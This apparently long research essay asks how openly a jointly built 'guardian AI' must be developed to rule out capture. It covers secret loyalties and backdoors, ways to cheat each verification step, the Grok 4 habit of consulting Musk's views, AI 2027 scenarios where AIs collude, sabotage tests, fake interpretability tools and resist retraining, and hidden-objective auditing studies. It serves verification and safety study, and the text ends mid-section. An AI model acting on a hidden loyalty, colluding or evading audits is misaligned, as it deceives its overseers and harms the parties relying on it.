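# Guardian AI: how open its development must be to rule out capture, and what that openness gives away

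## What a guardian AI is and what could be opened to inspection

A guardian AI is a very capable AI system that parties with different values build together and empower to enforce rules they have agreed on. The parties might be rival states or companies, and the rules might ban a class of weapons or set how the parties divide a shared resource. Nobody has built one. The idea assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and reliable methods for giving such a system the goals its builders intend.

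The proposal appears in a few sentences of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long essay on whether AGI would let institutions hold to fixed values for millions of years. The essay presents the idea as speculative and as a possible solution to commitment problems. People or institutions that disagree about values, but can agree on some goals that represent all their interests, might jointly design AI systems that embody the compromise. They could then give those systems the means to enforce it, including military capabilities.

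### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from a deal but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* recounts the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that this is one of two main reasons why rational states go to war. The other is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

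Suppose, for example, that two states dispute something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and the stronger state would have a 70% chance of winning. War is then worth 60 to the stronger state (70 less 10) and 20 to the weaker (30 less 10), so both prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. But suppose the stronger state's chance of winning will rise to 90% in a few years. War will then be worth nothing to the weaker state (10 less 10), and the stronger will be able to demand nearly everything. The stronger state can promise now not to do so, but nothing will hold it to that promise, so the weaker state may do better to fight now.

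Inside a country, courts and police enforce contracts. *Freeing Thucydides*, a later essay on the same idea that calls itself speculative, says countries lack an enforcer above them that can detect and punish cheating and can safely receive private information. States have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of military force, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty. But rival world powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them.

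*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why the founding parties might trust an AI system. Digital storage with error correction can keep a description of the agreed goals exact for as long as anyone maintains the copies. An AI system does not age, so the institution would not face succession crises, and it would not have to depend on human soldiers or officials who might change sides. The parties could also spend a long time putting difficult cases to the system before putting it in charge, so that it could rule on situations that no written text covered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the argument about storage solid. They are less sure that developers could give the system the intended values, or that those values would stay the same as it kept learning.

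The same durability makes a badly built guardian dangerous. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, the three argue, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. The same would be true of a guardian that secretly favoured one of its founders. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that somebody could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, and that every tool used to verify the system must also be verified. It replies that the parties do not need certainty, only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative. This seems right, but it makes the standard of proof depend on how bad the alternative is, so a party that expects to lose a war within months will accept doubts that a secure party would not.

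### Treaty-following AI

In a related proposal, each state has its own AI. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that obey their government except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. In the paper's simplest version, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. It identifies the treaty clauses that a goal or plan might breach, compares plausible readings of them, and estimates how likely a breach is. It refuses if that likelihood exceeds the legal risk that the treaty tolerates.

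Such agents are attractive because they might need less intrusive monitoring. Weapons inspections tend to expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi note that this has caused arms control agreements to fail before. Some checking is still necessary, though. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on the problem, points out that others will be very reluctant to sign a treaty with a party that cannot convincingly show that its agents will comply. States could publish the treaty text and the standing instructions they give their agents, but Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that each side would have to keep verifying that the other's agents actually run with them.

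A treaty-following agent only refuses to break the rules on its own state's behalf. It has no power over anyone else, and a government could try to give the forbidden task to another agent. A guardian acts against whichever party breaks the rules. Because all the parties depend on that one system, a single hidden alteration could put it under one party's control. But parties that build a guardian together have a natural claim to inspect it, which no state has over a rival's military software.

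A guardian also differs from a multinational project to develop AGI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, focuses on who governs the development of AGI, and one of its aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought expects member countries to demand checks and balances. Such a project could build a guardian, but it could equally build AI for ordinary economic use.

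### Capture and secret loyalty

Capture means that the guardian serves one party or a small group instead of the agreed rules, because of how somebody specified, trained or changed it. Capture need not involve anything concealed inside the model. For example, a party with better lawyers might get a clause into the rules whose effect the others notice only years later. A party might also tamper with the training, or slip something into an update once the guardian is in service. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* calls protection against this sort of tampering "integrity", meaning that no actor can make unauthorised or secret edits to the weights, the training data or the training infrastructure. Integrity in this sense would not stop a party from getting a clause that favours it into the agreed rules.

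Secret loyalty is the hidden form of capture that worries researchers most. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, calls that actor the principal and gives an adversary state and an AI company executive as examples. It also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model did defer to one person, but this alone does not establish that anyone designed it to.

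A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. The idea partly overlaps with that of a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* arranges secret loyalties along two scales: how broad the circumstances are that activate the loyalty, and how much freedom the model has in acting on it. A loyalty at the narrow end of both scales is very like a backdoor. For instance, a guardian might ignore any violation report containing a certain phrase. At the broad end, the guardian might judge for itself when its principal's interests are at stake and tilt every close ruling accordingly, so there would be no single phrase for an inspector to find. In the worst scenarios that *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes, disloyal systems also interfere in the training of their successors so that these share the loyalty.

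Showing too much creates two further dangers, proliferation and subversion. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who did not have them, which can happen even if the guardian keeps working perfectly. Subversion occurs when outsiders make the guardian fail or misjudge by exploiting what they know about it or can feed into it.

### What a project could open

An access regime is the set of rules on who may see or use which part of the project, where, when, and with what allowed to leave. A guardian project would have at least six things to write such rules for:

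- The specification is the written statement of the goals, rules and limits that the developers train the guardian to follow. Some AI companies already publish documents of this kind for their models. If the parties also teach the guardian by talking through difficult cases, part of what they agreed will exist only in the trained system and in the transcripts.
- The training data are the texts, examples, simulated tasks and human or automated ratings from which the model learns.
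- The code and algorithms are the programs that prepare the data and carry out the training, together with the methods behind them. A program is a file that the project can lock up, whereas an engineer can carry a method away in memory.
- The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run, copy and retrain the model.
- The training record is the log of data, code, settings and intermediate weights from which somebody could check a training run. It connects the other items, since it is what would show that this data and this code produced these weights.
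- The running system is the guardian in service: the weights plus its standing instructions, its tools, the filters on what goes in and out, and the hardware. Inspectors may have approved a set of weights that the machines are no longer using.

For the model itself, the depth of access matters as much as which items are opened to inspection. Black-box access lets an inspector only query the model and read its answers. The inspector can pose thousands of invented disputes and check each ruling against the specification, but learns directly only about the cases tried. White-box access lets the inspector examine the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes between question and answer. This gives the inspector a chance of noticing a hidden condition without having guessed it, though *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how the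 model will behave. Inspectors could in principle study the weights without possessing a copy by using an enclave, a sealed computing environment in which agreed code runs on secret material and only agreed results come out.

A project can also bind itself to a file without showing it to anyone. Cryptographers call this a commitment, in a sense that has little to do with the commitment problem between states. The project runs the file, say its complete training data, through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one character gives a different string, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The project publishes the string before training begins. When an inspector receives the file, perhaps years later, he computes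 the string again and compares the two. (If outsiders might guess the contents, the project adds a long random number to the file first, so that they cannot test their guesses against the published string.)

A match shows that the file is the one the project held when it published the string, but not that the file was harmless or that the project trained the guardian on it.

### Bostrom on the costs of openness

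Openness has drawbacks, so the parties might not want to publish everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early analysis of these drawbacks in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He was writing about ordinary AI development by competing laboratories, and he usually used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas to the whole world. But he also treated openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and he judged its forms separately.

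| What a developer opens | Bostrom's judgement | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Helps projects whose goals many people can accept, builds trust, and eases the pressure to trade safety for speed |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if it does not reveal too much else | Outsiders can contribute work and correct the optimism of insiders |
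| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Lets society prepare, but may intensify a race |
| Science, algorithms and source code | Beneficial in the near term, hazardous close to very advanced AI | Spreads useful technology, but brings competitors level with one another |
| Data | In many ways like source code | Privacy is an added complication, and many data sets matter only to one application |

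Bostrom's 2016 report of the same title details the mechanism behind the worry about source code and science. Once everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. A leader with rivals close behind cannot easily pause. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A careful team that stops to do it may lose its lead to a careless one. The leader also cannot use a safe design that runs, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and stay ahead. And the more developers there are near the front, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

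Levelling the field also makes it harder for a single developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom accepts this, but uses a deliberately simple model to show that openness does not always have this effect. Suppose building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and has all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people who share everything, the chance for each idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. With *ry* = 0.1 and three ideas to find, a team of ten is about 290 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher, though it is only ten times as large. Secrecy therefore favours big organisations. If all the ideas but the last are public, a group's chance of finding that one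 rises only roughly in proportion to its size, so small groups can compete. If the world already has computing power to spare and lacks only a final insight, openness would make it more likely that a small group captures the future.

Applying this to a guardian takes some inference. Bostrom uses "capture" to mean a small group winning the race to advanced AI, but a guardian's builders also have to fear tampering within their own project. His analysis supports opening the specification and gives reason for caution over the code and algorithms, at least late in development. He does not list the weights. The levelling effect ought to be stronger for them than for code, because somebody who obtains trained weights needs only enough computing power to run them, not the data or computing power used in training. How much a race matters would depend on who belongs to the project. If all the leading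 powers do, its disclosures mostly help outsiders and any member that keeps a separate programme at home.

A party can check something without it being made public. Bostrom thought it would be good to let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans without opening everything. He also considered whether a project could start open and close later, when the risks grow, but he objected that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits. Inspection rights in a guardian project have the same weakness, because a party that the others can shut out before the next update is again relying on their promises.

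## What must be shown to rule out capture

The statement "this guardian is not captured" is too broad to check directly, but the parties can split it into six narrower claims, any of which could be false while the other five were true. For each claim, the table lists a short name, the relevant material, and a cheat that would succeed if inspectors checked only the other five.

| Claim | What bears on it | A cheat that the other five checks would miss |
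|---|---|---|
| Agreement: the specification says what the parties agreed | The text in every language, the negotiating record, transcripts of the difficult cases | The rules count only missiles at fixed sites, and one party keeps all its missiles on trucks |
| Inputs: training used that specification and the declared data and code | The data and code, with commitments published beforehand | Engineers train on an earlier draft, which allowed 14 days' notice of an inspection instead of one |
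| Origin: the weights came from that training | The training record, including intermediate weights | An honest run takes place in full view, but the delivered weights come from another run that left out most images of one party's terrain |
| Loyalty: the weights hold no undisclosed loyalty | The weights, the model's internal activity, its answers to test cases | The declared data contain examples that teach the guardian to favour one party, and nobody notices them |
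| Deployment: the running system uses those weights | The machines in service, with their instructions, tools and filters | The country that hosts the machines loads a different model |
| Updates: later changes follow the agreed procedure | The log of changes, the approvals, a hash of each version | The guardian is sound on its first day, and one party alters it months later in an urgent security patch |

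Two of these cheats would get past an inspector who looked only for favouritism, because neither makes the guardian loyal to anyone. A guardian trained on the earlier draft applies the wrong rule to everybody, and one trained on few images of a party's terrain misses more violations there.

### The text and its interpreters

The agreement claim fails when the text has effects that some parties did not understand when they signed. A party that knowingly accepted a poor bargain cannot complain of capture. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, gives a domestic example. A government buys robots to replace its soldiers, and their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some cases the robots will then carry out illegal orders, including orders that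 help a coup.

No text covers every case, so whoever interprets the specification also has power over the guardian. Forethought considers three ways of dealing with ambiguity and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could follow what the authors of the text intended. But the authors may have had intentions that no other reader could see.
- It could defer to a committee. The committee could then use it to take power. Courts do not have this option today, because people would stop obeying a court whose rulings were unreasonable enough.
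- It could make its own judgement of what the text reasonably means. Somebody may then find a loophole that nobody anticipated.

Forethought's most confident advice is to put an enormous amount of effort and computing power into finding awkward cases beforehand, even absurd ones, and to test both the text and the models on them. In a guardian project, each party would want to run this search itself to find cases where a rival's clause works against it. To do so, it would need the full text and the ability to query the trained system, but not a copy of the weights.

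### How a loyalty could get into the weights

Forethought worries about secret loyalties mainly because they could let someone seize power with few human accomplices. At present, planting one in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work that would be hard to hide from colleagues. Once AI systems do most of the development, the head of a project could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Later models could inherit that loyalty, and one of them could eventually control military equipment. Even if an army tested the product it bought very carefully, that might be too late, because the developer's internal AI systems could already have put great effort into making it pass.

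Inspection of a guardian therefore has to start well before its weights are finished. If AI systems write the training code or generate the training data, the parties need to know which systems were used and who built them, because the party that supplies those systems has the best opportunity to cheat.

Forethought considers senior executives the most likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares a wider set of possible saboteurs. Nation states have few budget constraints and very high technical skill, but must break in, recruit an insider or compromise a supplier. Insiders can already reach the training infrastructure and data, but have only their own access and expertise. The founders of a guardian would have both the resources and the inside access, since each is a state or large company with its own staff in the project.

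Forethought therefore wants auditors to have comprehensive access to the model's internals and training data. Ideally they would also get the training code, the code that generated the data, the detailed history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs. Planting a loyalty may require very specific techniques, and auditors with all of this material would find them much easier to spot.

Some experimental evidence supports inspecting more than the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only query the models rarely found the loyalty. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the offending examples, although less precisely as they became rarer. But those samples came from the real training data. A party that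 wanted to cheat would hand over a clean set, so reading the data helps only if the parties can also establish that the project trained on the data they were given.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own on a controversial subject. Grok 4 appears to be the deployed model that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites. In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. When he asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes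 the model's displayed reasoning in another chat: "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

Grok readily repeated its standing instructions when Willison asked for them, and they did not mention Musk, though an instruction from xAI had been the obvious explanation. Those for controversial questions were to look for sources representing all sides. The behaviour also varied. In one user's chat, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides' arguments. His best guess was that Grok often looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought this was probably unintended.

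xAI gave much the same account on 15 July. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that since it was xAI's model it should find out what xAI or Musk might have said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI then added a line to the standing instructions, telling the model to give its own analysis and not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It published the change.

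Openness worked quite well here. Outsiders could see the instructions, the reasoning and the searches, and they found the problem within days of the release. They could not see the training data or the training record, so they could not rule out that somebody had deliberately trained the tendency in. xAI's explanation is plausible, and Willison had reached a similar one independently, but the public still has only the company's word on this point. The remedy xAI announced was a new instruction, which would not remove any tendency in the weights. Users were also lucky that the model had to look up Musk's views, because a guardian that had absorbed its owner's preferences during training would not need to search for them.

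### The system in service

The deployment claim has to cover more than the weights, because a few words of instruction can change whom a model favours. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models from different companies how much of a planned investment a fictional firm should cut. The firm's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and cutting the investment would raise this year's income at the expense of later years. Two sentences in the standing instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The other instructions, including an order to be objective, were identical.

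So and Imas compared cases where projected income just missed the target with cases where it just cleared it. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts larger by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. The gap between the two is small and statistically weak (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no significant effect. A follow-up on four of the models found a clearer difference, with an increase of 12.2% when the bonus would go to the model's own supervisor and 4.2% when it would go to another executive.

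The models were mostly small or old, and advising on a budget is very different from enforcing a treaty. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a guardian could favour whichever office its instructions name as its superior, even if every party had approved its weights and nobody had planted a bias. The parties would probably want the loyalty claim to cover such bias too, since it harms the disadvantaged party about as much as a deliberate one would.

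Even more simply, the host of the machines could leave the model and its instructions unchanged and filter out reports of the host's own violations. The guardian would then rule fairly, but only on the reports that reached it.

The parties need to be able to examine the system and confirm that it is the one in use. If they publish the weights, the instructions and the filters, anyone can study the files, but nobody can tell from the files whether the machines are running them. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware of exactly which software it is running, addresses that gap. But if only one party has examined the software, the others learn from attestation only that an unknown program is running unaltered.

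Every update raises these questions again. Forethought suggests that developers hash the weights immediately after training, store the hash in several safe places, and regularly check that the weights still match it. In a guardian project, every party could keep its own copy of the hash. This would expose a secret change to the stored weights, but approved updates change the hash too, so the parties also need rules on who must approve an update and on what evidence. Emergencies make this difficult. If outsiders are exploiting a flaw in the guardian, a repair may be necessary within hours, while a proper inspection could take weeks. A party that wanted to insert a hidden change could therefore wait for an emergency, or cause one, to avoid a full inspection.

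### Who inspects the inspectors

Rivals cannot accept each other's word on any of the six claims. A neutral inspectorate, the usual answer, could itself be captured. A party that bribed, infiltrated or blackmailed the inspectors could get a captured guardian certified as sound, so the inspectorate would become one of the most valuable targets in the world. Each further body set up to watch the one before it would have the same weakness.

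The inspectors' tools have the same problem. Forethought warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they are auditing. It adds that if a single project is far ahead of the others, only that project will have the expertise to check its models, and the AI systems it uses to check them might themselves be secretly loyal.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that China's leading AI is probably not serving China, and that they can prove it if given access to the weights. The Chinese leadership suspects a ruse and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own datacentres. China has older models build and run the tests, and the suspect AI passes. The Americans ask how long that AI has been in charge of datacentre security and whether it could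 have sabotaged the tests, and the talks get no further. A footnote raises the same problem with lie detectors, since China would not trust one built by American AI and one built by Chinese AI might be rigged.

The same story contains a jointly designed enforcer, Consensus-1. In both of the story's endings, the two countries' leading AI systems design it to keep the peace, and it replaces them on both sides under international monitoring. In one ending, neither designer is loyal to its own country. The public believes that Consensus-1 wants both nations to flourish, but it serves the interests of the two systems that built it and eventually kills nearly everyone.

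The other ending is closer to capture by one of the founders. The Chinese AI secretly offers the American one a deal at China's expense. The two negotiate a decoy treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to follow their real treaty over any later order and despite any attempt to retrain it. The American AI reports the whole discussion to the White House, but the Chinese AI tells its government only about the decoy. About two years later, the Chinese government falls after its own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress protests.

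In both endings the monitors verify deployment by checking that each side is replacing its old chips and models. The humans cannot check what the designers agreed or what the new system's aims are, because they left the design to delegates they could not oversee. The scenario is fiction and assumes designers far cleverer than any human inspector, so it is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is. *AI 2027* does not dismiss joint enforcers, either. It argues in a note to the web version that if developers knew how to make a superintelligence follow a specification, they could equally make it follow a treaty, and neither side would then need to trust the other's goodwill.

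Supporters of broad access would reply that we should stop relying on appointed inspectors and let everyone examine the AI's development. Much of their case is right, so I will present the strongest version of it.

 

Cheating is harder when thousands of specialists in rival countries can examine the same files, because the cheat has to keep all of them from noticing or speaking up, rather than corrupt a single inspectorate. Broad access also helps with false alarms. If only American experts have seen the weights and they report a hidden loyalty, China can call the report a trick. Making the files public lets experts from countries with no stake in the dispute repeat the analysis.

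Anyone who kept the published weights could also inspect them again later, when methods for finding hidden loyalties will probably have improved. A party tempted to plant one would have to evade inspectors ten years from now as well as today's. Even if the other parties shut an inspector out before the next update, they cannot take back what they have already published.

### How far the argument goes

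Publication helps only those who can interpret what is published. A government that receives a model's weights can do little with them without computers to run the model and specialists to study it. A poorer party would have to borrow experts from a richer one or use analysis tools built by somebody else's AI, and either way it would be trusting an inspector again. In *AI 2027*, a disloyal AI gives its overseers a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Weaker parties would therefore need their own computing power and trained staff as well as the weights.

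A published specification does not prove that the trained model follows it, either. An appendix to *AI 2027* explains that a company can write down goals and principles and train a model on them, but afterwards can only judge that the model seems to be following them so far. The model might be following them temporarily for some other purpose, or only in situations that resemble its training. This holds for present models too. Publishing the weights would let more people work on the problem but would not solve it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty written into a specification, but that a secret one calls for technical methods of detection.

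The regress of inspectors is also a weaker argument for publication than it seems, because each party can use an inspector of its own that it trusts. If every founder may send a team with equal access to everything, and any team can block the launch, a cheat has to deceive or corrupt every team, and no party depends on a neutral body. A rival might still recruit somebody on a party's team, but governments already run that risk with their own armies and intelligence services.

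This solution wrongly treats each party as a single actor. A head of state might be content with a guardian that secretly favoured him over his own legislature, and he would probably appoint the inspectors. When information is too dangerous to publish, Forethought recommends that AI projects inside one country share it with a significant number of employees, executive officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors should have deep enough access to confirm that the others receive accurate information and that any redactions are appropriate. A delegation drawn from several of these groups would be harder for one leader to control.

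Countries that did not found the project would have no team, though they might live under the guardian's military power. Publication may be their only protection. The specification, the hashes and the log of updates would be the most useful things to publish, because outsiders can read or compare them without a large computing budget. Weights, code and training data are less useful to a country that cannot analyse them, and the founders can share these with one another without publishing them.

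## What audits find at each level of access

The founders of a guardian project could share the weights, the code and the training data with one another, but sharing each one has drawbacks, so they need to know how much it helps an inspector. Researchers have begun to measure this by planting a hidden goal in a language model and asking people or AI systems that do not know the goal to find it. These experiments mainly test the loyalty claim, that the weights hold no undisclosed loyalty. The models are far weaker than a guardian would be, and most of the planted goals favour nobody in particular, so applying the results to a guardian takes some inference.

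### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the results of an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with a secret objective and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training.

The objective concerned reward models, AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and marking down answers that advise seeing a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that reported these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

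Although nobody had rewarded it for doing so, the finished model also exploited the other five errors, and new ones it read about in news articles during a conversation. It had therefore learned a general objective, roughly to do whatever reward models are said to score highly, as well as 47 separate habits. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for a broad secret loyalty, which would also affect behavior in cases the saboteur never trained the model on.

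Three teams received the weights and samples of the training data, including 4.5 million passages of general text. One passage in 10,000 was a planted document. A fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model. To win, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting supposed errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | How it found the planted documents | Researcher-hours |
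|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Examined the model's internal activity | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Catalogued odd behaviour, then examined internal activity | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but used only queries and data | Got the model to let slip some telling phrases, then prepared to search the data for them | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. An auditor works out what a feature means by reading the training texts that activate it most. One researcher in New York gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and one of the features that became active led directly to the planted documents. This took 90 minutes. The organisers had planned a single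 team with this tool, but most of the researcher's teammates were in California and still asleep, so they split the team in two to let the others continue.

Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. It wrote the opening words of the model's answers, phrased to suggest a private note about what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictional source of the 52 errors. The team was about to search the data for these terms when another search, for an invented personal name, happened to turn up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues do not think this luck changed the outcome.

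Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, noticing for example that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, it had too many possible explanations. It could not rule out that someone had trained in each odd habit separately, whereas the other teams could see that most of the training conversations looked normal.

The most informative comparison is between Teams 3 and 4. In practice, both studied the model only by querying it, but Team 3 could also search the training data, and it succeeded in about a seventh of the time Team 4 spent without success. In its summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic calls access to the data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams of different sizes and backgrounds.

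Even Team 1's success owed a lot to the training data. Marks and colleagues later found the same documents without using the model, by searching the data for passages similar in meaning to the New York researcher's sentence. The sparse autoencoder was more useful in other cases. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for similar text found only recipes, but the features active while it wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models.

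A guardian's inspectors should not expect the data to reveal as much. The planted documents described the model's objective almost in plain words, and a founder planting a loyalty would have no reason to include such a description.

### AuditBench

A year later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test with an AI system as the auditor. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others are closer to capture, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of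 them, some more strongly than others, not to confess.

The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a later test that used the same auditor, counted a success only if the final report named the exact hidden preference. This stricter standard is closer to what a party would need before accusing another of cheating.

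With the default tool set, the auditor could only converse with the model and write its standing instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% for this set in their March announcement and 35.5% in the current version of their paper. Four other sets each added another black-box tool, such as the ability to write the start of the model's answer, but none beat the default. The three most successful of the 13 sets used the same black-box techniques, but had a helper model write many varied prompts and give all the answers to the auditor. Their success rates were 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

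The remaining five sets were white-box tools, and their results were mixed. On the group of models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool altered the model's internal activity, which was intended to make it more honest. Overall success fell to 22.3% with this tool because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

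The results behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when a user discussed specific legislation. The default auditor found one version of this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With each of two helper-assisted black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

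White-box tools did not help with the models that favoured Anthropic's staff. The tool that worked had the model write messages in the role of a user. Some of these messages said the user worked at Anthropic, so the auditor tried the same claim and saw the model's feedback change. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the behaviour. A guardian that favours one founder would resemble these models more than a model that flatters users, so the parties should be cautious about assuming that deeper access always reveals more.

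### Evidence that the auditor fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without an auditor, whether a tool's output contained the answer. It often did, yet the auditor succeeded no more often when given that tool. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

Sometimes the auditor hardly used a tool. It never tried one of the plain black-box tools in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other cases, a tool drew the auditor away from better work. When it could read summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the model, it asked about a third as many questions of its own. The auditor also sometimes saw the evidence without understanding it. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only fitted the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems,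 but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a test of Anthropic's own procedure. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations, which a human auditor used to sort all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and overall scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them into one report.

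This result is encouraging about combining human and machine, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. They describe the result as evidence about overt sabotage, and expect models that hide their aims or pass off sabotage as honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

Inspectors could get all the access they ask for and still miss a loyalty planted in the model. They would need time to practise with the tools, preferably on models in which someone else had planted a loyalty, and permission to read individual records instead of the project's summary.

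### Weights and data are different kinds of access

The two large studies produced seemingly conflicting results on white-box access. Every team with the weights won the 2025 game, but those teams also had the training data, and one of them never used the weights. In AuditBench, where no tool set included the training data, tools that used the weights did worse than well-organised questioning. The results would be compatible if the training data was the main reason the 2025 teams won and today's white-box tools add only a little by themselves.

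Later work on the 2025 model supports this explanation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, gave AI auditors the same task, with both interpretability tools (tools for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal activity) and a search of the data. A single auditor succeeded 13% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that those auditors failed when their sparse autoencoder, one of the interpretability tools, was trained on text without the planted documents. The tool was therefore at least partly another way of searching the data.

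Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then separated the two kinds of access. Their new tool, a natural language autoencoder, uses two modified copies of the model under audit. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description must contain information about the activity. They trained the tool on general text that included none of the planted documents.

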